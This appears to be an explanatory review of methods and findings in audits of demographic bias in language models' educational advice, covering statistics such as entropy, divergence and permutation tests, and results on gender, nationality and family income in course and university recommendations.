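Mean share(R, g) = (1/|R|) × Σ (students of group g at university r ÷ all students at r)

One historically Black university can produce most of the difference between two lists' mean percentages of Black students. If the percentages at five recommended universities are 5%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 23.8%. Replacing the last university with one where 7% of students are Black lowers the mean to 7.2%, but lowers the median, the middle value, only from 8% to 7%.

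This affects how to interpret the study's findings. When users told Claude 3.5 Sonnet that they were Black, the mean Black share of its recommendations rose from 8.5% to 22.6%. Over a list of five, that is a total of about 70 percentage points. The model could have replaced one university where 10% of students are Black with one where 80% are, and left the other four alone. Or it could have replaced all five with universities where the share was 14 points higher. A student might welcome one extra suggestion and object to a wholly different list, but the mean share is the same in both cases. (*Where Should I Study?* has its own scores for demographic and geographic representation, which belong with its findings on nationality and income.)

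### Variety, and distance from a real population

A model might also give one group a narrower choice. *Entropy* measures how evenly a model spreads its recommendations over *d* possible options. If *pᵢ* is the share of recommendations that go to option *i*, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Dividing by log *d* puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. With four possible universities, a model that always names the same one scores 0, one that alternates between two scores 0.5, and one that names all four equally often scores 1.

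Entropy does not depend on which options a model names. A model that splits its advice evenly between nursing and teaching scores the same as one that splits it evenly between engineering and medicine. The score does depend on how many options the researcher counts as possible. A model that names ten universities equally often scores 1 if there are only ten to choose from, but 0.33 if there are a thousand.

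A more varied list isn't always better for the student. In the Italian audit, the feminine lists were more varied than the masculine ones. Benedetto and colleagues interpret this as a narrowing of men's options, but it could equally mean that the models spread women's options into fields further from what they would otherwise recommend.

*Jensen-Shannon divergence* measures how far a model's recommendations are from some other distribution, such as where people really live or study. If *P* is the distribution of recommendations, *Q* the real one and *M* the average of the two, then

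JSD = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)]

Dividing the divergence by log 2 gives a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). Suppose a group lives in equal numbers in two neighbourhoods and a model recommends only one of them. *M* is then three-quarters for the recommended neighbourhood and one-quarter for the other, and the divergence is 0.31.

Kantharuban and colleagues used both measures on advice about where to live, because they had fuller population data for neighbourhoods than for universities. When users stated their race, the models' recommendations had an entropy of 0.11 to 0.62, compared with 0.77 to 0.87 for the real populations, and a divergence from those populations of 0.51 to 0.88. In the most extreme case, the neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users contained only 7.8% of the Black residents of the study's three cities.

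The weakness of this comparison is that the real distribution includes existing inequalities. A model that recommended engineering to men and women in proportion to current enrolment would score a perfect 0 while reproducing today's gender gap. Jensen-Shannon divergence is useful for detecting when a model's recommendations differ from the real distribution, but it can't show what the model ought to recommend.

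### Ratings instead of lists

Some researchers avoid lists altogether. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, had six models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek Chat v3.2, act as school counsellors and choose one of four options for a student. For college advice, the options ran from going straight into the workforce (1) to a good university (4). The measure of bias is the average rating for a labelled student minus the average for "a student" with no label:

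Δ = mean(labelled) − mean(baseline)

If the model rates "a student" 3, 3, 4 and 2 on four occasions, and "a low-income student" 2, 3, 3 and 2, the averages are 3 and 2.5 and Δ is −0.5. Unlike the earth mover's distance, Δ shows which group was rated lower. But it treats every step on the scale as equal, so a fall from 2 to 1, which rules out college, counts the same as a fall from 4 to 3.

### How much difference does chance produce?

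Because replies vary at random, overlap will be below 1 and the earth mover's distance above 0 even if the cue has no effect. This chance difference is called the *noise floor*, and a difference between groups is informative only to the extent that it exceeds this floor.

In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to recommend brands to ten kinds of buyer, such as a solo founder or a shopper in Britain. Lists for different buyers overlapped by 0.22 to 0.35, but even repeated lists for the same buyer overlapped by only 0.42 to 0.51. The type of buyer therefore accounts for a drop in overlap of 0.12 to 0.20, and ordinary variation accounts for the rest of the difference between lists.

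Zheng's overlaps with the baseline are mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, but without a same-student comparison they don't show how much the demographic cues changed the recommendations. Comparing groups with each other helps somewhat. In one band of test scores, the overlap with the baseline was 0.336 for men's lists and 0.301 for women's, with confidence intervals that did not touch. But greater variation in the replies to women could produce this gap without any shift in the typical recommendation.

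A *permutation test* estimates the noise floor from the data. In the earlier example, the distance between the four STEM scores from men and the four from women was 2.5. If gender made no difference, any four of the eight scores could equally have been the men's. There are 70 ways to choose those four, and 14 of them produce a distance of 2.5 or more. A distance this large would therefore occur by chance 20% of the time, which is too often to count as evidence of bias. The average distance across all 70 divisions is 1.36, so chance would typically produce more than half of the observed distance.

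Larger samples can be divided in too many ways to list, so researchers shuffle the group labels at random instead. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025), a study of image generators, shuffled them 10,000 times for each of 360 combinations of model, object and demographic group. Compared with the shuffled results, the real divergence from the baseline was significant at the 1% level in 269 combinations. Chance alone would produce about four such results.

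A direct check is to repeat identical prompts, as *BiAxisBias* (2026) did 640 times. Another is a placebo test, which Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) used in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They had models rank applicants whose names all suggested the same race and sex, then divided the applicants into meaningless groups and looked for "bias" between the groups.

Benedetto and colleagues do not report a permutation test, but their other comparisons give a rough idea of the floor. Across all prompts, the masculine, neutral and baseline lists were 0.22 to 0.36 apart on STEM Magnitude, well below the 1.20 between masculine and feminine lists. For first-person prompts the corresponding figures were 0.20 to 0.23 and 0.50, which is a less comfortable margin. When a parent asked about a child, masculine and feminine lists were 0.57 apart, but masculine and baseline lists were 0.61 apart, so nothing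 singles out the feminine form. (Some of these smaller distances may be real effects of the word endings, in which case the true floor is lower.)

All of these tests can mislead if they treat every reply as independent. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which has about two billion data points, warns that samples this large inflate statistical significance. Its solution is to average the scores for each entity, then test the averages. An audit of course advice with ten women's names and ten men's would therefore compare 20 averages, even if the researchers had collected thousands of lists.

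### Many comparisons, and differences too small to matter

A test at the usual 5% level flags one comparison in twenty even where no bias exists. Adamczyk and colleagues made 756 comparisons between labelled students and the baseline, so they could have expected about 38 false alarms. They used the *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results reported as significant.

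The procedure ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with 0.05 × k/m. It then accepts every result up to the last one below its threshold. With p-values of 0.003, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.20, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The first three results pass. The fourth fails, though it would have passed as a single test with a threshold of 0.05. In the counselling study, 111 of the 756 comparisons passed, far more than chance would explain.

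A correction for multiple comparisons accounts only for the comparisons that researchers include in it. If they try overlap, STEM Magnitude and entropy but report only the measure with the most striking result, the correction leaves out the comparisons made with the other two. Choosing the main measure before collecting the data prevents this.

Statistical significance is also a poor measure of how large a difference is. Zheng's overlaps of 0.336 and 0.301 differ significantly, but for lists of ten they correspond to about 5.0 and 4.6 majors in common with the baseline, a difference few students would notice. With enough replies, an audit can detect any difference, however small, so auditors need to decide how large a difference would matter.

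Auditors need to make the same decision before calling a model fair, because a non-significant result may only mean that the audit was too small. Vohra and Ravikiran planted biases of known size in their data to test what their audit could detect. They recovered a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. They also fixed a margin in advance, 0.067 places in a ranking, based on the largest gap in an earlier study. For hiring, their data ruled out a penalty of that size against Black applicants. For lending and medical triage, the data were too imprecise to rule it out, so "no significant bias" is weaker evidence of fairness there. None of the studies of course advice discussed here has set such a margin, and it isn't obvious what it should be. One fewer engineering suggestion in a hundred lists is trivial for a single student, but it may matter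 across a country where millions ask for advice.

### When opposite biases cancel out

If one chatbot recommends engineering to men 20 percentage points more often than to women, and another does the reverse, the average gender difference across the two is zero. But a student normally asks only one chatbot, and would get biased advice from either.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in how often 24 models refused requests for help with gaining or removing power. Refusal rates averaged over the models differed by at most five percentage points across eight languages. Within individual models, the differences were much larger than chance would produce, but the language refused most often varied from model to model, so the biases largely cancelled in the average. Averaging over tasks can have the same effect, which is a reason to be cautious about the net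 rate of harmful stereotypes that OpenAI reports.

The usual solution is to drop the minus signs and average the sizes of the differences, as Adamczyk and colleagues do for some of their results. This brings back the noise floor, because random differences no longer cancel either. Martorell and colleagues give an example in which changing a cue alters a model's decision on four requests. If three of the four changes go one way, the score is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but even with no bias, the average score for four changes is 0.375. They therefore subtract the score expected by chance. To check the method, they swapped pairs of politically neutral countries, which should give a result of zero, and got −0.004.

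Adamczyk and colleagues rely instead on a repeat test, in which five runs of one model gave ratings that correlated at 0.89. This shows that the ratings are fairly stable, but much of the correlation may reflect that some questions always get higher ratings than others. The test does not establish how large an average difference would be if the labels had no effect, which readers need to know to interpret differences of less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale.

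## Does a student's gender change the courses suggested?

A student's gender has changed the courses suggested in most audits so far. Models tend to recommend engineering and technology more often to men, and social science and caring subjects more often to women. The size of the difference depends heavily on how the student asks, and one recent test with full biographies found almost no difference.

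### What an Italian word ending changed

The most detailed evidence comes from the Italian audit by Benedetto and colleagues. It used 639 prompts, 39 without names and 600 with them. The total of 6,570 requests seems to be for each of the eleven models, because the calculation doesn't multiply by the number of models. That would make about 72,000 requests in all.

Without a gendered word in the prompt, the models most often recommended industrial and information engineering, along with economics and statistics. They frequently suggested computer engineering but hardly ever computer science. With feminine endings, they recommended engineering less and political and social sciences more. The researchers scored each sector by its position in a list, from 5 points for first place to 0 for absence, and averaged the scores. In every model except GPT-3.5, political and social sciences scored highest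 on the feminine lists, with gaps of 0.5 to 2 points between feminine and masculine lists.

Masculine and feminine lists differed by 1.20 points on the 15-point STEM scale, and about 7% of the feminine lists had almost no STEM (scores of 0 or 1).

Men were also at a disadvantage, because their lists covered a narrower range of disciplines. The masculine endings probably did little to cause this, since the models' default was already narrow and the masculine lists stayed close to it. On the main axis of the compressed sector data, the masculine lists were only 0.14 from this baseline, while the feminine lists were 1.44 from it.

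### The way the student asks

The table separates the three kinds of prompt behind the figure of 1.20, all without names. Both scales run to about 15.

| Who the prompt is about | Masculine to feminine, STEM score | Masculine to baseline, STEM score | Masculine to feminine, main axis | Masculine to baseline, main axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user ("I am a student") | 0.50 | 0.21 | 1.05 | 0.16 |
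| The model ("You are a student") | 2.62 | 0.26 | 2.74 | 0.34 |
| The user's child ("My daughter") | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.19 |

The first-person prompt is closest to what a student would type, so the best single estimate of the STEM distance for a student is 0.50. This is about the effect of moving one STEM course up one place in every second list. The third-person prompt is closest to what a parent would type. The second-person prompt, which calls for role-play, contributes about 70% of the sum of the three STEM distances. The 7% of feminine lists with almost no STEM come from all three kinds of prompt, so the share may be lower for women who write in the first person.

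The student's gender changed which disciplines the models suggested more clearly than how much STEM they suggested. The main axis depends most on the positions of political and social sciences and of industrial and information engineering in the lists. In first-person prompts, the gap between men and women on this axis is more than six times the gap between men and the baseline. In parents' prompts, the STEM score doesn't show that "daughter" changed the advice more than "son" did, but the feminine lists are well separated from both the masculine and the baseline lists on the main axis.

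Benedetto and colleagues think that developers' efforts to reduce bias have worked for ordinary questions but left the underlying associations in place, so they reappear when a question is phrased unusually. This is plausible. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) tested Apertus-8B-Base, a model trained only to predict text, on an unfinished sentence about what someone with a new degree wants to become. Likely continuations included "nurse" and "teacher" after women's names, and after men's names "professional", which could lead to "soccer player" or "musician". But the second-person result may instead arise because a model playing a female student imitates the choices that women in Italy make, rather than giving advice.

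### How much a name adds

Adding a first name increased the distance between men's and women's lists from 1.20 to 1.73 on the STEM score. Benedetto and colleagues conclude that between 61% and 76% of the bias seen with names is already present with word endings alone. They get this range by dividing each distance without names by the matching distance with names:

- STEM score: 1.20 / 1.73 = 69%
- main axis of the compressed data: 1.54 / 2.03 = 76%
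- second axis: 0.56 / 0.92 = 61%

These percentages compare two sets of prompts and don't separate the effect of endings from the effect of names, because some of the prompts with names also contain gendered words. Chance also adds to every distance, which matters more for the smaller number in each pair. If chance accounted for 0.3 of both STEM distances, the first figure would fall from 69% to 63%.

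Even so, a word ending had most of the effect of a name. This makes the bias hard for an Italian student to avoid, because even if she doesn't give her name, ordinary Italian will usually reveal her gender. Gender-neutral endings would help only partly. In first-person prompts, the lists for these endings had STEM scores closer to the men's, but on the main axis they were much closer to the women's lists (a distance of 0.22) than to the men's (0.84).

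### Newer models were not always less biased

Larger models generally showed less bias than smaller ones from the same company. For example, GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o mini, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Release date predicted bias less well than size did. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite improved on the two older Gemini models, and its STEM scores varied less with gender than those of any other model in the audit. But Claude 4 Sonnet was no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-3.5, the oldest of the eleven, was among the least biased in the disciplines it recommended. The newest models in the audit date from 2025, so these results don't establish how today's models behave.

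Later training can also change the direction of a bias. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) followed a model through three stages of post-training, the training that shapes how a model answers users. It measured how often the model treated a worker as a woman when the prompt gave no gender. The odds rose at every stage, from 2.3 times those of the original model after the first to 3.1 times after the third. After the third stage, the model treated workers as women more often than women's share of the workforce would justify in all but the most male-dominated occupations. The study did not test advice to students, but it gives a reason not to expect gender bias to fade with more training.

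The choice of chatbot can affect the suggested courses as much as the student's gender. Medicine scored between 2 and 3 points in GPT-4o's lists and close to 0 in those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. That difference is at least as large as any between the scores for political and social sciences in men's and women's lists.

### Two early studies of GPT-3.5

In 2023, Zheng carried out one of the first audits of this kind. He built student profiles from California's test results for that year, varying the test score, race, economic status and gender, and asked for suitable college majors for each profile. At the 50th percentile, the majors suggested had a STEM score of 0.98 for men, 0.77 for women and 0.51 for LGBTQ+ students. The study treats "LGBTQ+" as a third gender, although the label also covers sexual orientation. The STEM scores of the three groups did not differ significantly in the top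 20% of test scores or the bottom 10%.

Zheng's sample prompt described the model as having a deep understanding of demographic factors as well as test scores. This wording encourages the model to use a student's background, so the study may overstate how much that background affects the answers to ordinary questions.

Due, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used a more natural question, in which a child gives a name and an age and asks ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) for ten things to become when they grow up. They asked it in English, Danish, Catalan and Hindi, with ages between 10 and 16, and collected 80 answers for each combination of gender and age. Girls got significantly fewer STEM suggestions in all four languages. In one extreme pair of 15-year-olds, eight of Aiden's ten suggestions were in STEM, compared with two of Isabella's.

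Some differences appeared only within fields. In English, ten-year-old girls and boys received suggestions for specialist medicine almost equally often, but 13 of the girls' 24 suggestions were for paediatrician, compared with 3 of about 25 for boys. Other results don't fit the usual stereotypes. In Hindi, girls received the suggestion "doctor" more often than boys, though they also received "teacher" much more often.

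### Ranking the same list of majors

In open-ended audits, a course can be missing from a woman's list because the model ranked other courses higher or because that course never came up. Dai, Ma and Wu (2026) removed this ambiguity in *LLMs Amplify Gendered Empathy Stereotypes and Influence Major and Career Recommendations* by giving models 16 majors to rank for a high school student who was male, female or of unstated gender. Language models had rated eight of the majors, such as mathematics and mining engineering, low for the empathy they require, and the other eight, such as nursing and psychology, high.

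The table shows how strongly the language models favoured the high-empathy majors, calculated from the study's statistical model. Zero means no preference, and each extra 0.7 roughly doubles the odds that a high-empathy major ranks above a low-empathy one.

| Student in the prompt | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 3.12 | 2.61 |
| Gender not stated | 2.66 | 0.75 |
| Male | 0.35 | −0.60 |

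Suggestions for men and women differ greatly in both English and Chinese, but comparing each with the suggestions for a student of unstated gender shows which gender word changes them more. In English, the models treated a student of unstated gender much like a woman, so "male" accounted for most of the difference. In Chinese, "female" changed the ranking more than "male" did. In Italian, the default lists were close to the masculine ones. There seems to be no general rule about which gender's suggestions differ more from the default.

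A high-empathy major is not necessarily a worse recommendation either, since the group includes clinical medicine, which the models rated as more attractive than any other major except computer science. The result shows that the advice follows a stereotype about empathy, which could keep a man from a career in medicine as easily as a woman from one in aerospace.

This stereotype may be stronger in models than in people. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues asked models and human participants to guess the gender of characters in short stories. When a character comforted or helped someone, the models answering in English chose "woman" 43 percentage points more often than the people did. Neither this study nor the Italian audit tested human advisers, so how chatbots compare with them remains an open question.

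### Explanations for male and female students

Gender can also affect how a model teaches a subject the student has already chosen. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) gave models explanations of the same topic at three or five levels of difficulty and asked them to pick the best one for a particular kind of student, such as a "female student". The researchers also asked the models to write their own explanations, then measured the reading level. They tested nine models, with the fullest tests on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B.

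The direction of the bias varied between models. GPT-4o gave female students easier texts than male students when choosing among news articles. Gemini and Llama gave female students harder texts, contrary to the stereotype, both when they chose texts and when they wrote them. Weissburg and colleagues count both directions as harmful, because a text that is too hard can hold a student back as much as one that is too easy.

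They also report that bias was lowest for gender and race and highest for income and disability. This ranking deserves some caution because their formula, as written, divides each label's score by the spread of scores within its category. Doubling every gap between male and female students would therefore leave the result unchanged. The scores are better evidence of which students got harder texts than of how much harder those texts were.

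### Is gender all the model has to go on?

The main objection to these audits is that they give the model little information besides gender. Some evidence supports this. When Due and colleagues added mathematics as a favourite subject, all ten suggestions were in mathematics. The gender gap Zheng found also disappeared among the strongest students, perhaps because a high score favours a STEM recommendation more than gender counts against it.

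A model doesn't have to use gender just because a prompt contains little else. The models answered the baseline prompt, which contains even less, and they could have given everyone the same mix of courses. Fewer women than men enrol in engineering, which would be a good argument for using gender if the task were to predict what a student will choose. But the student asked which courses to consider, and past enrolment is a poor guide to that because it partly reflects what earlier students heard from parents and teachers.

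Stating an interest does not always remove the difference either. In *Where Should I Study?*, women and transgender users still got many social-policy suggestions after the prompt emphasised a strong engineering background. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) gives an example in which someone with a master's degree in computer science asks Llama 3 what to study next. The man's list opens with business administration and information systems, and the woman's with data science and artificial intelligence. The woman got the more technical advice here, though a single pair proves little. The mathematics example from Due and colleagues could also hide a difference, because if every suggestion is mathematical, a count of STEM suggestions cannot show whether a model points girls toward teaching and boys toward finance.

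Two studies found little or no gender bias. In *Bias-Aware AI Chatbot for Engineering Advising at the University of Maryland*, Kartholy and Panchal (2025) built a chatbot to help new students choose a major and found no stereotyped answers in their sample. They had written its instructions to prevent bias, and a chatbot for an engineering school has few opportunities to steer women away from engineering altogether.

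Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, ran a stronger test. They gave Llama 3.3 70B full biographies of undergraduates, changing only the name and pronouns, and had it write 400 career plans for men and 400 for women. For each gender, 67.5% of the plans recommended a male-dominated occupation (one in which more than 60% of workers are men). When the researchers instead told the model to follow stereotypes, 93.5% of the women's plans recommended a female-dominated occupation, so the measure could clearly detect bias. With 400 plans per gender, chance could still have hidden a real gap of about six points. In the version that showed no gap, the researchers had also told the model to consider only experience and skills and to avoid gender stereotypes, so either the biographies or these instructions could explain why men and women got the same advice.

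## Do nationality and family income change the universities suggested?

In the main audit of this question, all three models suggested lower-ranked universities to students who described themselves as poorer. Nationality made less difference than one might expect, because the models suggested universities in the United States and Britain to students from almost everywhere. All three were small models from 2024, and the evidence on larger ones is mostly indirect.

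### 360 invented students

For *Where Should I Study?*, Krithi Shailya and three colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They built 360 student profiles from every combination of 40 nationalities, three genders (male, female and transgender) and three economic classes. They sent each profile to each model ten times, or 3,600 requests per model for each version of the prompt.

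In the prompts used in *Where Should I Study?*, a student finishing an undergraduate degree wants to apply for a master's and asks for three universities, with their programmes, "where I have a good chance of acceptance". The student gives their gender, nationality and "financial background", which is low-class, moderate-class or high-class. In one variant, covered in the section on remedies, the student also asks for the universities to be regionally accessible. In another, the student names their field and mentions a distinction and "stellar internships".

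Few real students would say they have a "low-class financial background". The phrase makes the cue very obvious, so the results probably show how much the models' suggestions can change, rather than how they respond to a passing remark about money.

### Most recommendations went to two countries

Depending on the model, between 52% and 80% of the recommendations were for universities in the United States or Britain. If the models had recommended only universities in each student's own country, the figure would have been 5%, since American and British are two of the 40 nationalities. Random picks from the 1,503 universities in the 2024 QS World University Rankings, the list the study used, would have given 19%.

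The models also kept returning to the same universities. Gemma named 96 in 22 countries, so each came up about 72 times on average. Mistral named 229 in 27 countries and Llama 481 in 61. (Llama also produced nearly twice as many recommendations as Gemma, which accounts for some of its greater variety.)

Shailya and colleagues also tested prompts that gave only one fact about the student. The table shows the university each model recommended most often when that fact was nationality.

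| Nationality | Gemma 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | Chicago | Edinburgh | UC Berkeley |
| British | Oxford | Edinburgh | Imperial College London |
| Chinese | Oxford | Edinburgh | MIT |
| Nigerian | Oxford | Edinburgh | Manchester |
| Indian | Oxford | Edinburgh | Illinois Urbana-Champaign |
| Cuban | Oxford | Edinburgh | UC Berkeley |

Llama suggested the same university most often for all six nationalities, and Gemma did so for five of them. This bias is in the models' default suggestion, so comparing the results for Nigerian and Indian students would mostly miss it.

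Dudy, Tholeti and colleagues (2025) found a similar concentration in advice about places. In *Unequal Opportunities*, they asked models which American cities and towns to move to, visit or start a business in. The models consistently over-represented some kinds of places and under-represented others, and the researchers warn of a "rich-get-richer" effect. Some of the questions came from real Reddit posts, including one from someone who wanted to open a coffee bookstore in Oregon.

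The *Supplementary material for Unequal Opportunities* (2025) describes two measures of concentration that would also work for universities. The *concentration index* is the share of all recommendations that goes to the *k* most popular places. The *Theil index* uses the whole distribution:

T = (1/M) × Σ (fᵢ/μ) × ln(fᵢ/μ)

*M* is the number of different places named, *fᵢ* is how often the model named place *i*, and *μ* is the average of these counts. Suppose a model makes ten recommendations, eight for Oxford and one each for Leeds and Cardiff. The concentration index for the most popular university is 0.8, and T is 0.46. If the model had named all three equally often, T would be 0. The formula leaves out places that the model never names, so a model that recommended only Oxford and Cambridge, equally often, would also score 0.

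### Is it the country or the famous name?

The models may favour the United States and Britain themselves, or they may favour famous universities, many of which are in those countries. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) tried to separate these two explanations in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*. They had four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, score candidates out of ten for scholarships, jobs, loans, grants and policy proposals. The candidates had identical credentials apart from their university, which was MIT, the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), Framingham State University in Massachusetts, or the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador.

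A prestigious university added 0.19 points to the score and an American one added 0.13. The confidence intervals overlap (0.09 to 0.28 and 0.04 to 0.22), so it isn't clear that prestige mattered more. UNAM, a prestigious Mexican university, scored 7.53, and Framingham State, a little-known American one, scored 7.47. Chance could easily produce that difference. For scholarships, neither effect was statistically significant. There was only one university of each type, so some of the differences may be specific to those four names.

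These models judged applicants rather than advising them. Still, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache cite an earlier finding by Gupta and Ranjan that top-ranked institutions received 72% of model suggestions, although they account for less than 9% of real enrolment. If models favour prestigious universities, that would explain much of the concentration in two countries, even without a bias toward the countries themselves. Either bias would have much the same effect on a student in Lagos, who would get a list of British universities.

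### Poorer students got lower-ranked universities

Shailya and colleagues scored each recommended university's reputation by its place in the QS rankings:

Rep = (1200 − rank) / 1199

The top university scores 1, and any university ranked below 1,200th or not ranked scores 0. The table gives each model's average score by class, along with the university it named most often when class was the only fact in the prompt.

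| Class in the prompt | Gemma 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.65 (Oxford) | 0.90 (Oxford) | 0.96 (Stanford) |
| Moderate | 0.57 (Chicago) | 0.85 (Edinburgh) | 0.67 (UC Los Angeles) |
| Low | 0.55 (Boston University) | 0.79 (Edinburgh) | 0.57 (Texas at Austin) |

Mistral's score fell by 41% from high-class to low-class students, while Gemma's fell by 16% and Llama's by 12%. With 1,200 requests per class and model, chance is very unlikely to explain Mistral's drop. The suggested subjects also changed with class. When class was the only fact given, Llama most often suggested finance to high-class students and data science to the others, while Gemma switched from economics to public policy.

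A score of 0.96 corresponds to an average rank of about 44th, and 0.57 to about 514th. Mistral's average of 0.57 for poorer students could mean that it suggested universities ranked around 500th, or that two-fifths of its suggestions scored zero and the rest ranked as highly as those it gave rich students.

Gemma's results suggest that many of the universities it named scored zero. Its American and British universities averaged 0.97 and 0.99 on a version of the score scaled within each country, which means it mostly named the best-known ones, but its overall average was only 0.59. Some of the zeros may be for small colleges that QS doesn't rank, and others for names that didn't match the list. Mistral's switch from suggesting Stanford to Texas suggests that at least part of the class difference is real, but the size of the drop in rank is uncertain.

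### Did the students ask for this?

Shailya and colleagues call the pattern "digital gatekeeping", because the models filter out top universities before a poorer student can apply, even though many of those universities offer scholarships. But the student in the prompt mentions their financial background and asks where they are likely to get in. A human adviser would probably take both into account, so some of the variation comes from answering the request.

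However, the models suggested lower-ranked universities to poorer students, and a lower-ranked university isn't necessarily cheaper. The audit did not record fees, living costs or scholarships, so it can't show whether the universities on poorer students' lists were cheaper. The advice was useful if they were, but otherwise it steered poorer students towards less prestigious universities without saving them money.

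Another problem is that the basic prompt asks for universities where the student has "a good chance of acceptance" but contains no grades. The model can estimate the student's chances only from gender, nationality and class. If it takes wealth as a sign of strong grades, it will suggest better universities to richer students. That is a stereotype, but the prompt gives the model little else to use. Stanford rejects nearly all its applicants, so on a literal reading of the request it is a poor suggestion for anyone, and the poorer students got the better answer.

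The prompt variant in which every student has a distinction would allow a cleaner test, because a model could then infer little about grades from wealth. The published reputation scores by class come from the basic prompt, which does not mention a distinction. A prompt that mentioned money but asked only for the best courses in a subject would also help to separate affordability from ability.

### How well the courses fit the student's subject

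Llama and Gemma matched men's interests better than those of women or transgender students. To measure this, the researchers used Llama 3 70B to sort programmes into five broad subject areas, had people check the sorting, and calculated the Jaccard coefficient between the student's areas and the programme's. For an engineering student, a pure engineering degree scores 1, a degree that counts as both engineering and natural science scores 0.5, and a social work degree scores 0.

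| Gender in the prompt | Gemma 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Female | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Transgender | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

*Where Should I Study?* singles out Gemma's score for transgender students as the most alarming result, but Llama had an equally large gap between male and transgender students, at 0.16. Mistral also did worse for women than for men, by about as much as Gemma did.

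These scores have two weaknesses. One of the five areas combines social sciences with management, so the measure would not detect a model steering a woman from economics to social work. Also, the three scores for Llama in the table average 0.70, while its scores for the three economic classes average 0.63. Both sets should cover the same answers, and the numbers of usable replies would have to be quite uneven to explain the difference. Gaps of a few hundredths therefore mean little, although the larger ones between male and transgender students probably still hold.

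### Testing the demographic score

Shailya and colleagues combine these measures into a *Demographic Representation Score*, which is meant to show how well a recommendation suits a student. It is the average of three terms: reputation, subject fit and accessibility. Accessibility depends on distance:

Acc = e^(−λd)

Here *d* is the distance in kilometres between the capitals of the student's country and the university's country. The decay rate λ is 0.0001 for high-class students, 0.0005 for moderate-class students and 0.001 for low-class students. A university 6,000 km away therefore scores 0.55 for a high-class student, 0.05 for a moderate-class student and 0.002 for a low-class student. The researchers wanted moderate-class students to score between 0.2 and 0.6 at 6,000 to 8,000 km, but the rate they chose gives scores far below that.

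The paper acknowledges that distance is a crude substitute for cost. Havana is about 1,800 km from Washington and 7,400 km from Madrid, so for a moderate-class Cuban student, any American university scores 0.40 and any Spanish one scores 0.02. Visas, fees and language could all make the Spanish university easier to attend. Every university in the student's own country scores 1, however expensive it is.

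The published accessibility figures don't seem to follow from this formula either. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a high-class student's score can't fall below 0.135, but Gemma's average for these students is 0.125. Scoring unrecognised universities as zero or using a different decay rate could produce this lower average.

The combined score is also calculated inconsistently, as the paper's tables show. For Gemma and Mistral, it is the average of accessibility and reputation alone. Mistral's overall figures of 0.1786 and 0.7355, for example, average to the published score of 0.457. Subject fit is left out, presumably because the basic prompt names no subject. For Llama, the breakdown by gender and class also adds only two terms but divides by three, which gives an overall score of 0.39. Another table in the same paper divides the sum by two and gives 0.58.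 The 0.39 figure would rank Llama below Mistral, but Llama is well ahead when both scores are calculated the same way.

(One other figure, Gemma's accessibility score of 0.1728 for women, looks like a misprint. Changing it to 0.1328 makes both the combined score and the overall average come out right.)

Leaving out subject fit changes which group seems to do best. Based only on accessibility and reputation, Llama's corrected scores are 0.57 for men, 0.58 for women and 0.59 for transgender students. Adding the subject-fit scores reverses the order, with 0.64 for men, 0.62 for women and 0.60 for transgender students. This calculation probably mixes two versions of the prompt, so the exact values aren't reliable. But if a group can score highest while its members get the least relevant courses, the score is a bad guide to fairness, and the separate measures are more informative.

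### Testing the geographic score

The *Geographic Representation Score* is meant to show how well a model covers a country's universities. Each country's score is the square root of two factors multiplied together. The first is the share of the country's ranked universities that the model named at least once, divided by the country's share of all ranked universities in the world and capped at 1. The second, reputational coverage, is the average reputation of the universities named, weighted by how often each was named and scaled so that the country's best scores 1 and its worst scores 0.

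For a country with *T* ranked universities, of which the model named *n*, the representation factor works out as

(n/T) ÷ (T/1503) = 1503n / T²

Dividing by T² makes the cap very easy to reach for countries with a small *T*. When *T* is 38 or less, a single university is enough. Canada's *T* is 30, so a model that only ever mentioned the University of Toronto would get the maximum score for representing Canada. The table shows the results for Llama, with the numbers of universities calculated from the published shares.

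| Country | Ranked universities | Named by Llama | Needed to reach the cap | Reputational coverage | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 197 | 47 | 26 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Britain | 90 | 74 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Canada | 30 | 21 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| South Africa | 11 | 11 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Nigeria | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| India | 46 | 1 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

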